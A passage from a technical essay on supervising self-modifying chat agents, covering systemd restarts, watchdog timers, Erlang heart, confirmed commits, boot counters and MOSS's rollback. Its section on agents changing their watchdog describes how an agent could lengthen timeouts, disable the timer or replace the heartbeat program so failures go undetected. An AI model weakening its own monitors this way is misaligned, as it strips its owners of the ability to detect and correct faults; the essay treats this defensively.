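The manual recommends `on-failure` for long-running services. However, an agent that restarts itself by exiting cleanly and relying on the service manager to bring it back needs `always`, because under `on-failure` it would stay down. The ordinary termination signal also counts as a clean exit, so under `on-failure` the gateway would stay down if another program ended it with that signal.

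By default, systemd waits 100 milliseconds before restarting a service and allows five starts in ten seconds. Once a service reaches that limit, systemd stops restarting it automatically and does nothing else unless the owner has configured an action such as a reboot. According to systemd's manual, a person or a timer can still start the service after the ten seconds have passed, and automatic restarts then resume.

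Stapelberg (2024), in *systemd*, describes a service that crashes 100 milliseconds after each start, perhaps because its network address is not ready. The service starts at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and at one second systemd refuses to start it again. If the network comes up two seconds later, the service stays down. Stapelberg turns off the limit on restarts on servers so that everything eventually starts after a temporary fault.

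With slower crashes, the limit may never apply at all. Let $d$ be the delay before a restart, $c$ the time the process takes to crash, $B$ the number of starts allowed and $I$ the length of the interval. Successive starts are $d + c$ apart, so the first forbidden start would come $B(d+c)$ after the first one. The limit stops the loop only if

$$B(d + c) < I.$$

With the defaults, $5(0.1 + c) < 10$, so $c$ must be below 1.9 seconds. Suppose the chat agent's gateway takes three seconds to load, read its configuration file and reject it. With default timing and `Restart=on-failure`, systemd would restart it every 3.1 seconds, or about 28,000 times a day, and never reach the limit.

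The same arithmetic explains how an OpenClaw gateway could restart about 60 times in 31 minutes while caught in the loop between systemd and OpenClaw's duplicate check. Its starts were roughly half a minute apart, so no ten-second interval contained more than one. A limit of five starts in five minutes would have ended the loop after about two and a half minutes.

Lengthening the delay between restarts is a compromise between retrying forever and stopping. Since version 254, systemd can multiply the delay by a fixed ratio at each step until it reaches a maximum. With a first delay of 10 seconds, a maximum of 160 and four steps, the ratio is $(160/10)^{1/4} = 2$, so the delays are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and stay at 160. A crash loop then uses few resources, and the service still recovers at most 160 seconds after a long outage ends.

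A process can also use its exit code to indicate that a restart is pointless. The setting `RestartPreventExitStatus=` lists exit codes after which systemd leaves the service down. OpenClaw's gateway exits with code 78 when its configuration is invalid, so an owner who listed 78 would get one failed start and a readable log instead of a crash loop, though the agent would still be down.

### An agent that stayed down after its own updater stopped it

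Even with `Restart=always`, systemd does not restart a service stopped with `systemctl stop` or an equivalent request (last row of the table). This exception lets administrators take a service down for maintenance, but it also applies when a program makes the request, including the agent's own updater.

One user, Agent Paaru, reports this problem in *My Auto-Update Killed the Agent It Was Supposed to Upgrade*. An OpenClaw gateway ran as a systemd service with `Restart=always` and automatic updates turned on. Twice, the agent stopped replying after an update, and the user had to log in and start the gateway by hand. The system log showed that the service had stopped during an update attempt, the update had failed, and nothing had restarted the service until the manual start hours later. A separate log of restarts had no entry for the failed attempt.

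Agent Paaru thinks the updater stopped the service and then failed before launching the script meant to restart it. This is an inference, because the logs don't record the exact step at which the update failed, but it fits systemd's documented behaviour, which is not to automatically restart a service it was told to stop. The service manager was still working, and a start command brought the agent back. Paaru turned off automatic updates and kept only the check for new versions.

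### Wactorz: supervising code that a model wrote

Wactorz (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source system for running agents in homes, laboratories and factories. It applies Erlang's ideas to code that nobody has reviewed. When a user asks in a chat for an automation, such as turning on a lamp when a camera detects a person, a language model writes Python code for it. Wactorz then starts the code as a new agent while the rest of the system keeps running. The design treats faults in this code as normal.

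Wactorz responds differently to different faults:

- If the code does not compile, Wactorz reports this to the user and does not restart the agent. The same text will fail to compile every time.
- If the code runs but keeps raising errors, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to the model, which writes a repair. Wactorz installs the repair and saves it.
- If the agent crashes, a one-for-one supervisor restarts it alone, and it reloads its saved data. If it keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each new attempt, at first minutes and eventually as much as an hour.

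The supervisor never stops trying to restart a crashed agent. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that if an agent crashes because something it depends on is unavailable, the outage usually ends, but if the supervisor stopped restarting the agent, it would stay down until someone noticed. The supervisor therefore restarts a permanently broken agent about 24 times a day. The drawback is that an agent may stay down for up to an hour after its dependency returns.

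Separating compile errors from other failures is an easy and reliable way to recognise one class of persistent fault, but most bad edits compile. A syntactically valid edit that crashes the agent every time could keep failing once an hour indefinitely unless the model repairs it or a person intervenes.

Kasnesis and colleagues write that a repair "restores liveness, not intent". In a recorded demonstration, the user asked for an agent that counted detections and divided the count by zero once it reached ten. The agent raised the error three times in four seconds, the model rewrote the code, and the count continued from ten. But the repaired code no longer performed the division the user had asked for.

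The paper concludes that classical supervision makes model-written code safe enough to run unattended. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which is one run of one scenario with a deliberately planted fault. The paper reports no repair rates across models or types of fault, and removing a division by zero is among the easiest repairs.

Wactorz's main program runs the agents, the supervisor and the monitor that checks on them in a single operating-system process. A check before execution blocks some dangerous operations, but Kasnesis and colleagues say that code can get around it, and nothing isolates agents in the same process from one another. Many agents take turns on one scheduling loop, so an agent that entered an endless calculation without giving up its turn could freeze the supervisor too. Users can reduce the risk by placing model-written agents on a separate machine or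 in a restricted container. When Wactorz installs itself on a remote machine, it runs there under systemd, which can restart the whole process.

### Faults that restarting does not fix

A supervisor misses any fault that leaves the process alive, including hangs, wrong answers and a wrong chat password. systemd's time limits on starting, reloading and stopping do not catch a hang in the middle of a task. systemd can restart a service that stops sending heartbeats, but only if the owner turns this on and the service's code sends heartbeats.

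Slow failures can also go unnoticed because each restart succeeds. If an edited harness leaks memory and dies every three hours, the restarts are too far apart to reach any of the limits above, and the owner may notice only that long tasks never finish. Counting restarts over a week would reveal the problem, but that requires a separate record because the limits cover only seconds or minutes.

Restarting can also repeat actions. If the gateway dies after sending an email but before recording it, the restarted agent may send the email again, and in a crash loop it may do so at every restart. Candea and Fox require most requests in a crash-only system to be idempotent, meaning that carrying one out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Reading a file is idempotent, but sending a message or making a payment is not, unless the receiving service can detect duplicates.

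## Watchdogs that act when heartbeats stop

A watchdog can catch the hangs that a supervisor misses, because it acts when heartbeats stop. The gateway sends heartbeats at regular intervals, and each one resets a timer. If the timer runs out, the watchdog restarts the gateway or the whole machine. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide for software in vehicles, defines the trigger as an expected action that does not occur. The watchdog needs no report from the failed program, so it can respond to a crash, a hang or a lost connection, but it cannot tell which one occurred.

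*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an instrument that at first had no such check. It photographs developing fruit flies, and a language-model agent helps run it. Early in the instrument's development, a simple loop collected the pictures through the live-stream service. Unrelated work on the dashboard stopped that service, nothing restarted it, and the experiment lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed. The developers then gave picture-taking its own supervised service, a check for stalls and a heartbeat sent to the outside. In a later 26-day run, the camera kept working while the agent was logged out for 11 days.

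"Heartbeat" has a different meaning in some agent software. In *CORAL* (2026), where agents search for better solutions to research problems, a heartbeat is a prompt that a manager program sends to the agent. By default, the manager sends a prompt to reflect after every scored attempt. An agent that hangs before its next attempt gets no prompt, so these heartbeats can't be used to detect a hang.

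### From the agent to the hardware timer

The program that watches the agent can also fail, so designers often add a second watchdog to monitor it. The agent sends heartbeats to the monitoring program, which sends its own, through the operating system, to a hardware timer. *Hardware watchdog timers*, written for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes a timer that counts at a fixed rate towards a threshold. Software has to reset the count before it gets there, or the timer abruptly reboots the machine. The count doesn't depend on the machine's software, so it continues even if the operating system has locked up.

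On Linux, systemd can be the monitoring program. The `WatchdogSec=` setting requires a service to send systemd a message within each timeout. If the service fails to do so, systemd terminates it with a signal that can also save a copy of its memory for diagnosis, then restarts it if `Restart=` allows. A second setting, `RuntimeWatchdogSec=`, makes systemd start the hardware timer and contact it at least twice per timeout. Both settings are off by default. The second also needs a hardware timer, which servers and embedded devices commonly have but the owner's home computer may lack.

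| What stops | What responds | What restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's heartbeats | systemd | The agent's process |
| systemd | The hardware timer | The whole machine |
| The operating system | The hardware timer | The whole machine |
| The machine's power supply | Nothing on the machine | Nothing |

In this arrangement, a hung agent does not cause a reboot, because systemd keeps resetting the hardware timer while it deals with the agent. Nerves, a platform for building devices with Erlang, ties the timer to the Erlang runtime, which checks itself and sends messages to a monitoring program that resets the timer. If the messages stop, the device reboots. The reboot happens even if the monitoring program hangs too, but it interrupts everything else on the device.

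### Erlang's heart program

Nerves adapts heart, a monitoring program that comes with Erlang. When Erlang starts with the `-heart` option, the runtime launches heart as a separate operating-system process and sends it heartbeats through a pipe, a one-way channel between two programs. The default timeout is 60 seconds, according to Erlang's *heart (kernel v11.0.3)*. If no heartbeat arrives in that time, heart kills the old runtime and runs the command in the environment variable `HEART_COMMAND`, which might start Erlang again or reboot the machine.

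The program's source code, Ericsson's *heart.c*, shows that heart can act before the timeout. If the runtime dies, its end of the pipe closes, and heart waits a few seconds for it to finish exiting, then runs the command. If the runtime sends notice of an orderly shutdown, heart exits without running the command. An updater that shuts Erlang down properly and then fails would therefore leave the agent down, much as Agent Paaru's gateway stayed down under systemd.

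A plain heartbeat shows only that the runtime can still send one. A programmer can make the heartbeat more informative by adding a callback, a function that the runtime calls before each heartbeat. If the callback returns anything except `ok`, or raises an error, the runtime does not send the heartbeat. For the chat agent, the callback could check that the control loop has completed a step in the last ten minutes whenever a message is waiting. Another option is to test whether the runtime's schedulers, which divide processor time among Erlang's processes, are still responding.

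Several things can weaken this protection:

- If nobody has set `HEART_COMMAND`, heart prints a warning and exits without killing or restarting anything. A hung runtime stays hung and no longer has a watchdog.
- The running system can replace the command with another one through a call named `set_cmd`. The replacement is temporary, and the next runtime goes back to `HEART_COMMAND`, but a wrong replacement is in force just when the current runtime fails.
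- The callback disappears on reboot, so the new version has to register it again. If the agent's edit has removed the line that does this, plain heartbeats continue and the check is gone without any error.
- On operating systems that lack a monotonic clock (one that never jumps when someone corrects the time), a correction longer than the timeout looks like a long silence. heart then tries to reboot a healthy system. Linux has a monotonic clock, so the chat agent's computer should not have this problem.

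Nerves has a partial remedy for the missing callback. A developer can require the program to report within a set time, such as 15 minutes, that it has finished initialising, and can place that report just after the line that registers the callback. A new version that never reaches this point fails the requirement. But both lines are in the program's own code, so an edit that deletes the registration and keeps the report would still pass.

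heart also exits after running its command once, and depends on the new runtime to launch a new copy. Suppose `HEART_COMMAND` starts Erlang directly, and the agent's edit makes the runtime fail before it has launched heart. Then neither the agent nor its watchdog is running. A service manager outside Erlang could still restart the runtime, and a command that reboots the whole machine would at least run the normal startup sequence again.

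### The Linux watchdog interface

Linux represents the hardware timer as a special file, `/dev/watchdog`. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (2002), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that opening the file starts the timer and writing anything to it resets the timer. The simplest monitoring program writes to the file every ten seconds without checking anything, so the writes show only that Linux can still run a small program. The documentation suggests that a better program could first check that a web server responds. For the chat agent, it could check that the gateway answers on its network port.

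Closing the file may turn the timer off, which is convenient when an administrator wants to stop the monitoring program for maintenance. However, Linux also closes a program's files when the program crashes, so a crash of the monitoring program can leave the machine without a watchdog.

With the magic close feature, the driver turns the timer off only if the program wrote the letter V just before closing the file. A crashing program is very unlikely to do that, so the timer keeps running and resets the machine. With `nowayout`, nothing can turn the timer off once it has started.

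| What the monitoring program does | Basic driver | Magic close | `nowayout` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs with the file open | Machine resets | Machine resets | Machine resets |
| Crashes | Timer turns off | Machine resets | Machine resets |
| Writes V and closes the file | Timer turns off | Timer turns off | Machine resets |

In these cases, the machine resets only if no program contacts the timer again before the timeout. An administrator who stops the monitoring program under `nowayout` therefore has perhaps a minute to restart it.

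Red Hat's *About the Kernel Watchdog* lists `nowayout` as off by default and warns that, with this setting, running `wdctl`, which displays the watchdog's status, turns the timer off. An agent that was only inspecting the machine could disable the watchdog this way, and nothing would visibly go wrong until the next hang.

Some hardware can also give a warning shortly before the reset. If the timeout is 60 seconds and the warning is set for 10 seconds before it, Linux gets the warning after 50 seconds without a heartbeat and can use the last 10 seconds to save diagnostic records. This is useful after a self-modification because a reset erases the process's memory, including most evidence of why it hung.

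### How long detection takes, and how a slow start can fail forever

Suppose the chat agent's gateway sends a heartbeat every $h = 30$ seconds, and systemd's timeout is $T = 60$ seconds. systemd's *sd_watchdog_enabled(3)* recommends this ratio, one heartbeat per half timeout. If the gateway hangs just after sending a heartbeat, systemd waits the full 60 seconds. If it hangs just before the next heartbeat is due, 30 of those seconds have already passed. The detection delay $D$ therefore satisfies

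$$T - h \le D \le T, \qquad \text{here } 30 \le D \le 60 \text{ seconds}.$$

Erlang's heart can take slightly longer, up to about 65 seconds, because it checks the time every five seconds while no messages arrive and acts only when more than 60 seconds have passed.

Users wait longer than the 60-second timeout. If systemd needs up to 10 seconds to end the hung process and the new one takes 40 seconds to start, the outage lasts up to $60 + 10 + 40 = 110$ seconds, ignoring systemd's brief pause before a restart. Cutting the timeout to 10 seconds would reduce the maximum outage to 60 seconds, but systemd would then kill a healthy gateway whenever its heartbeats paused for more than 10 seconds. A single call to a language model can take minutes. If the control loop sends heartbeats only between steps, the timeout has to be longer than the longest legitimate step.

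An agent often goes longest without a heartbeat while it is starting up. Suppose a simpler watchdog reboots the machine if no heartbeat arrives within the same 60 seconds of the agent's launch. The old version of the agent starts in 40 seconds. The agent then installs a new version that has to convert all its old conversation records at startup, which takes 75 seconds. The watchdog reboots the machine before the conversion finishes, and the new version has to start the conversion again, so the machine keeps rebooting.

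| Seconds after launch | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts loading | Starts loading and converting records |
| 40 | Sends its first heartbeat | Still converting |
| 60 | Running | The watchdog reboots the machine |
| 75 | Running | Would have sent its first heartbeat |

The reboot discards the partial conversion, and the new version starts over. If the machine takes 20 seconds to boot, each cycle lasts 80 seconds, and the watchdog reboots the machine 1,080 times a day. The new version's only fault is that it needs 15 more seconds to finish the conversion. It would have passed a test run without the watchdog.

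Raising the timeout to 120 seconds would let the new version start, but every later hang could then go undetected for two minutes. systemd avoids this compromise by setting separate limits for startup and heartbeats. Its watchdog begins counting only after startup is complete. A service that needs longer to start can request more time if it does so before the startup limit expires and keeps repeating the request. With a startup limit of five minutes and a heartbeat timeout of 60 seconds, the new version would start normally.

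This works only if the service reports when it is ready. Otherwise, systemd usually treats startup as complete as soon as the process exists, so the 60 seconds would begin at launch. Also, if a separate thread keeps requesting more time while the startup code is stuck, the startup limit never takes effect.

### Heartbeats from a stuck agent

The same problem can occur after startup. Programmers often send heartbeats from a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same process, so that a long model call does not interrupt the heartbeats. If the control loop then gets stuck waiting for a tool, the thread keeps sending heartbeats and the watchdog does nothing.

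*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state, adds a progress counter to each heartbeat. The agent increases the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. If heartbeats keep arriving but the counter has not risen within a declared time, an observer can tell that the agent has stalled. The specification recommends setting that time for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, because generating images can take far longer than generating text.

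A chat agent may complete no steps for hours overnight when nobody sends a message, so the watchdog should apply the limit only while work is waiting. A rising counter shows only that the agent is active. An agent that calls the same broken tool every ten seconds completes a step each time, so detecting the problem requires checking what the agent does.

Another option is to send heartbeats from the loop that does the work, so that they stop when it stops. Each agent in Wactorz, the system from Kasnesis and colleagues that supervises model-written code, sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. A monitor tracks the heartbeats, and each call to an agent's main processing function has a time limit. If a stuck agent freezes the whole Wactorz process, the monitor freezes too. On remote machines, a systemd watchdog could detect the freeze if the heartbeats to systemd come from the blocked loop.

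A watchdog can also monitor traces of the agent's work instead of heartbeats. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a separate scheduler that checks how long ago the agent's last session was active and restarts a session that has stalled for longer than its normal period. The agent doesn't need to send a heartbeat, so it cannot send a misleading one. However, the scheduler restarts sessions only during set active hours, so a session that stalls outside them may stay stalled for much longer.

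### Restarting the same bad code

A watchdog can stop a hung version of the agent and restart it, but like a supervisor, it starts whatever version is on disk. So it would not help the chat agent recover from the misplaced setting.

Rebooting the machine clears more than restarting one process. It can fix a jammed device driver or a machine that has run out of memory, but it doesn't change what is on disk. It may also defeat systemd's restart limit, because systemd counts recent restarts in memory and loses the count when the machine reboots. A watchdog that reboots the machine can therefore prolong a crash loop that the limit would have ended.

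An abrupt reset can even create a persistent fault. If the timer expires while the agent is replacing its own package, the reset may leave some files from the old version and some from the new on disk. The agent might have finished the update with another minute.

Some hardware records whether the watchdog caused the last reboot. The Linux kernel interface has a flag for this, and Nerves reports whether the last boot followed a power-on or a watchdog reset. A startup program outside the agent could read this record and start an older version of the agent after several watchdog resets in a row.

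### When the agent can change the watchdog

Many watchdogs accept instructions from the program they watch. systemd's *sd daemon* (2013) added a message that lets a running service change its own heartbeat timeout. An Erlang program can remove heart's callback, and a Nerves program can postpone reboots for 15 minutes by calling `snooze`. On Linux, a program with access to the watchdog device may be able to lengthen the timeout or, if `nowayout` is not set, turn the timer off.

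These calls have good uses, such as during a long maintenance job, and an agent could misuse them without intending to escape control. Suppose the watchdog keeps interrupting the agent during a two-hour data import. The agent looks for the cause, finds the 60-second timeout and raises it to a day. The import finishes, but the next hang goes undetected for up to 24 hours.

A mistake the agent makes in the running settings lasts only until a restart, when systemd goes back to the timeout in the service's configuration file and Erlang's heart goes back to `HEART_COMMAND`. An edit to the configuration file survives restarts. `nowayout` gives limited protection here because it only prevents a program from turning the timer off. If the agent replaced the monitoring program with a script that writes to `/dev/watchdog` every ten seconds, the timer would never expire, even if the gateway had failed.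 The agent therefore should not be able to change the watchdog's settings or the program that feeds it.

### When the whole machine fails

A hardware timer can restart a machine but cannot replace a machine whose power supply has died. *Watchdog supervision*, from the software-architecture guide arc42, recommends testing for this kind of failure by shutting down the machine that runs the watched program. The watchdog should be somewhere the shutdown does not affect, and should still detect the failure and switch to a replacement. The chat agent's owner could unplug the home computer before leaving and see whether an alert arrives.

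Suppose the gateway sends a message every five minutes to a small monitoring service on a rented server, and the service alerts the owner after 16 minutes of silence. Two lost messages in a row would not trigger an alert. The alert should go by text message or another route that does not depend on the agent's chat account, since a wrong chat password could be the fault.

A dead computer and a broken home internet connection look the same from the rented server. This matters little if the monitoring service only sends an alert. But if it also starts a replacement agent while the original is still running scheduled jobs at home, both could answer the same messages when the connection returns.

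The monitoring service can also fail, and an owner who gets no alert would assume that everything is working. The fruit-fly instrument in *Big Brains, Tiny Board* avoids this by sending the researcher a scheduled message that the camera is still operating. If the instrument, its connection or the messaging service fails, the message does not arrive. The researcher is then the last watchdog and has to notice the missing message, which is easier to overlook than an alarm.

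## Replacing the agent from outside and reverting unless the new version is confirmed

To return the chat agent to the settings that worked, a program outside the agent must keep the old version and be able to switch back to it. A supervisor or watchdog can't do this. Even a switch to a good version has to be completed from outside the agent, because the old process must exit before the new one can take over.

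### Why a process cannot reliably replace itself

MOSS, Cai and colleagues' system for rewriting OpenClaw's source code, runs the gateway in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and libraries. To install a new version, MOSS stops the container and starts another from a new image, the stored package that a container runs from. A program inside the container would stop with it and could not start the replacement, so the program that does this runs on the host, the machine outside the container.

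A process can avoid the gap in two ways. It can start its successor first and exit once the successor looks healthy, but both gateways need the same network port and chat connections, so the new one has to pass its test without them. On Linux and macOS, a process can also load a new program over itself without exiting. The two versions then never run at the same time, but if the new code fails at startup, the old code is already gone and nothing left in the process can restore it.

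OpenClaw agents have a similar problem when they restart their own gateway from a command line. The command runs as a child of the gateway, so stopping the gateway can kill the command before it starts the new gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*, a detached helper process does the restart on a Mac. OpenClaw refuses to stop or uninstall the gateway from inside it, and instructs the user to run those commands in a separate terminal. On Windows, the gateway hands the restart to the system's task scheduler. The restart command there reports only that the gateway accepted the request, so someone has to run `openclaw gateway status` afterwards to learn whether the new gateway works.

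### Changes that lapse unless someone confirms them

A provisional change takes effect immediately, but the system reverts to the old version unless a person or program confirms the new one within a set time, called the probation period. Like a watchdog, the mechanism acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive, but it restores the old version before restarting.

Suppose a small program outside the gateway handles the chat agent's configuration this way. At 14:00 it copies the old file, installs the new one, restarts the gateway and starts a ten-minute timer. The misplaced setting makes the gateway exit, so no confirmation arrives. At 14:10 the program restores the old file and restarts the gateway. The outage lasts ten minutes instead of the rest of the owner's trip. A program that also detected the gateway's exit could have reverted at once.

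The drawback is that a good change is also reverted if nobody confirms it. Three older mechanisms handle this risk with different rules for what ends the probation period and who confirms the change.

### A router's timed commit

Network engineers often configure a router over a connection that passes through the router itself. A wrong entry can cut that connection, which leaves the engineer in the same position as the travelling owner. Juniper's routers have a command for this, `commit confirmed`. According to Juniper, the command makes the router check the new configuration's syntax, activate it and start a timer, which runs for ten minutes by default. If the engineer enters a plain `commit` before the timer expires, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise, the router returns to the previous configuration and notifies all logged-in users.

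The name "confirmed commit" is confusing, and Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, proposed clarifying that it means a commit that still has to be confirmed. The final step is the "confirming commit", which this mechanism cannot undo.

Programs can make the same kind of change through NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* lists the allowed confirmation period as one second to 4,294,967,295 seconds (about 136 years). A program can postpone the deadline indefinitely by repeating the request. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* describes a management program that uses timed commits by default for every change to devices that support them.

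The router runs the timer, and the engineer or program at the other end of the connection confirms the change. The confirmation has to travel over the connection that the change might have broken, so its arrival shows that the existing session works, but not that a new one could be opened or that customers' traffic gets through.

People forget to confirm, and the router then undoes a good change. One engineer on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, described forgetting without a reminder, and so setting the router's rollback timer to five minutes and a kitchen timer to three. The engineer waits, presses enter a few times to check that the session still responds, and then commits to confirm the change.

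Reverting is harder if the device reboots during the probation period. *Re: More confirmed-commit issues* (2005), a message to the group that designed NETCONF, describes a new configuration that makes the device crash while starting. If the timer exists only in memory, each crash erases it. The device restarts with the same bad configuration and crashes before a new timer could expire, so it never reverts. The message proposes saving a flag in permanent storage so that the device restores the old configuration before it starts up. It also rejects treating a deliberate reboot as confirmation, because an attacker with no account could then confirm a change by getting the device to reboot.

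The standard adopted this position. The 2011 text that Hansford quotes requires the device to revert if the timer expires or the device reboots for any reason. It must also revert if the session that made the change ends, unless the client asked for the trial to outlast the session. A client that asks for this supplies an identifier, and any session that presents the identifier can confirm the change.

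Another objection in the 2005 message also applies to agents. A second administrator who doesn't know that a timer is running may change the configuration during the probation period and lose the new edits when the timer expires. An agent that corrects one setting at 14:00 and another at 14:05 could lose both if the timer expires at 14:10. It should either wait for the first edit to be confirmed before making the second or treat the two edits as one trial.

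### Erlang releases that a reboot undoes

An Erlang system can load new code while it runs. A release is a complete set of its applications at particular versions, along with the runtime. In Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling*, an operator unpacks a new release, installs it, and later makes it permanent by calling `make_permanent`. After installation but before that call, the new release is running, but files on disk still list the old one as permanent, so a reboot starts the old release.

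In this arrangement, the probation period has no time limit and lasts until the next reboot. Whoever calls `make_permanent` confirms the change. If the new release hangs the runtime, Erlang's heart program causes the reboot, so the documentation requires systems that use release handling to run with heart. The command that heart runs must check which release is recorded as permanent, because a command that always started the newest code would restart the faulty release.

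If an error during installation is recoverable, Erlang/OTP's *release_handler (sasl v4.4)* restores the old application settings and the system keeps running. Other errors force a restart.

Erlang can replace application code in place, but the runtime cannot replace itself. To upgrade the runtime, the release handler writes a temporary startup file that combines the new runtime and core libraries with the old version of everything else, then shuts the runtime down. The heart program starts the new runtime from this file, and the remaining upgrade steps run after the restart. The release handler gives heart the command for this restart, so a mistake in `HEART_COMMAND` does not affect it.

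A release that works badly without crashing can stay in use indefinitely, because only a reboot ends the trial. A good release that nobody made permanent can also run for months until a power cut brings back the old one. A power cut five minutes after an upgrade undoes the upgrade even if the new release didn't cause the outage.

### Two copies of the system and a boot counter

Boot counters allow a new version several attempts to start, so it isn't rejected because of one power cut. Many Android phones have two sets of system partitions, called slots. The phone runs from one slot and writes an update to the other, so the working version stays intact. When the phone restarts, the bootloader, a small program that runs before the operating system, tries to start the updated slot.

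According to the Android Open Source Project, each slot has a retry count, usually three, that falls by one at every start until something marks the slot as successful. If the count reaches zero first, the bootloader marks the slot unbootable and selects another slot that has worked before. The bootloader therefore holds the counter, but it must leave marking a slot as successful to the new system.

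A version with intact files but a serious bug can pass the check that leads to this mark. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that a program called `update_verifier` reads parts of the new system and checks them for corruption. It does so before most services start, so that none of them can make a change that would prevent a return to the old slot.

At the start of the next update, Android marks the running slot as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing. The reasoning is that a system that can start an update can also receive a repair. But the update then overwrites the other slot, so the broken version is the only fallback until the new one is marked successful.

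On Linux computers, systemd can work with the bootloader to do something similar with several stored versions. systemd's *Automatic Boot Assessment* keeps the counter in the name of a small file that describes each version. The first number in the name is how many tries are left, and the second is how many the bootloader has made. A new version that fails every time goes through these stages if its name begins with `+3`:

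| Start | Ending of the new version's file name | Version that starts |
|---|---|---|
| First | `+2-1` | New |
| Second | `+1-2` | New |
| Third | `+0-3` | New |
| Fourth | `+0-3` | Previous |

If a start succeeds, systemd removes the counter from the name. The administrator decides what counts as success, such as having no failed services. In one of the documentation's examples, a desktop computer waits until one minute after a user has logged in and opened a program before confirming a version.

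A boot counter advances only when the machine restarts, so recovering from a new version that hangs also requires a watchdog to restart the machine. The chat agent's slow new version, for example, was caught in a loop because the watchdog rebooted the machine before the agent finished starting. A counter that allowed three tries would end the loop by returning the machine to the old version after three 80-second cycles, or four minutes. The counter would have to select the agent's own version, though, because switching between operating systems doesn't change a configuration file in the owner's account.

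*Boot Count Limit* describes the boot counter in U-Boot, a bootloader common in small devices. When the count passes a limit, U-Boot runs an alternative startup command, so application code has to reset the count after each good start. If nobody has defined the alternative command, U-Boot waits at an interactive prompt, which doesn't help an owner who is far from the device. Switching on the power sets the count back to 1, so repeatedly unplugging a stuck device may keep postponing its recovery.

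### How MOSS replaces the agent

MOSS, published in May 2026, applies a timed trial to a self-modifying agent. A coding agent on the host edits OpenClaw's source code to fix tasks that went badly, and MOSS builds the result into a candidate image. Before the swap, temporary containers started from that image repeat those tasks several times. These containers have no access to the live agent's network or its users' data, so a candidate that passes can still fail in real use. Cai and colleagues therefore consider rollback mandatory.

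The MOSS paper also explains why the system does not run the old and new versions side by side and move users across gradually, as large web services do. There is only one copy of the agent, tied to one set of conversations, memories and credentials. Two live copies would need a way to share or migrate that data. MOSS instead stops one container and starts the other, and keeps user data on a separate volume that both can use.

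The swap has these steps:

1. When a candidate passes its trials, MOSS notifies the user through the agent's ordinary chat and waits. The user has to ask for the new version.
2. The gateway writes a swap-request file to disk in a single operation, so that no program can read a half-written request.
3. A long-running process on the host, the host-daemon, looks for this file every two seconds. When it finds one, it restarts the container from the candidate image.
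4. A 90-second window begins, in which the host-daemon probes the new container every 5 seconds.
5. Each probe makes four checks. The last heartbeat must be at most 30 seconds old, the container must be running, and two of OpenClaw's status commands must succeed.
6. Three passes in a row commit the swap. If the window ends without them, the host-daemon goes back to the last-known-good image.
7. The host-daemon notifies the new gateway of the outcome, and the agent receives this as a system message on its next turn.

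To revert, the host-daemon looks up the last-known-good image in a separate record rather than in the swap request. If the request specified the fallback, an old request left on disk could keep sending the system back to an outdated or broken image.

MOSS would not undo the chat agent's misplaced setting, because configuration files are on the volume that both containers use. The old image would start, read the same bad file and exit. MOSS protects the agent only from its own changes to source code, so configuration edits need a separate mechanism that reverts them unless they are confirmed.

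In its one reported case study, MOSS raised the agent's mean score on four office-audit tasks from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round of edits. The main change added 177 lines to OpenClaw and removed one, and the language model stayed the same. The gain was measured on the same four tasks that guided the edits, and only one task's mean passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75. The study's only swap succeeded, so the results don't show how often the host-daemon would catch a bad version or restore a good one.

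### What three passes in a row prove

The published figures can be used to calculate how likely the host-daemon is to keep a version with an intermittent fault. A 90-second window with a probe every 5 seconds contains 18 probes. Suppose a faulty version has a one-half chance of passing each probe, independently of the others. The host-daemon keeps it if it passes any three probes in a row.

It is easier to count the sequences in which this never happens. Let $N(n)$ be the number of sequences of $n$ results with no three passes in a row. For $n \ge 3$, such a sequence must end in a fail, in a fail and one pass, or in a fail and two passes. What comes before that ending can be any shorter sequence of the same kind, so

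$$N(n) = N(n-1) + N(n-2) + N(n-3), \qquad N(0)=1,\ N(1)=2,\ N(2)=4.$$

This gives $N(18) = 66{,}012$ out of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ equally likely sequences. The chance that the host-daemon keeps the faulty version is

$$1 - \frac{66{,}012}{262{,}144} \approx 0.75.$$

Three coin flips all come up heads only one time in eight, but a run of three heads is much more likely somewhere in 18 flips, because it can start at any of 16 positions. A stricter confirmation rule lowers the chance of keeping a bad version but raises the chance of rejecting a good one that occasionally fails a probe.

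| Chance of passing one probe | Kept if 3 passes in a row are enough | Kept if it needs 6 in a row | Kept if all 18 must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.07% | Almost never |
| 50% | 75% | 11% | Almost never |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 15% |

Requiring six passed probes in a row would remove most of the half-working versions, but it would also reject about one in 25 versions that pass 90% of their probes. That looks like a good trade if the owner can easily request another attempt.

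Real probe results are not independent. A gateway that repeatedly runs for 40 seconds and then crashes will pass several probes in a row almost every time, so even the stricter rule would keep it. A single heartbeat can also satisfy several probes. If the new gateway sends one as it starts and then hangs, that heartbeat is recent enough to pass the next six heartbeat checks. The container also keeps running, so only the two status commands can reject the hung version before its third pass.

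### Confirming too early

MOSS waits at most 90 seconds for a new version to be confirmed, and most versions will need much less time. If the first probe comes 5 seconds after the restart, a version that starts well can become permanent after 15 seconds. The rest of the window mainly helps versions that start slowly. The chat agent's version, which takes 75 seconds to start, would pass the probes at 80, 85 and 90 seconds and just succeed, while a version that took 81 seconds would be rolled back.

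Faults that need time or a particular event can easily outlast such a short trial. Suppose a fault strikes at random, on average once an hour. The chance that it appears within a probation period of $T$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-T/60}.$$

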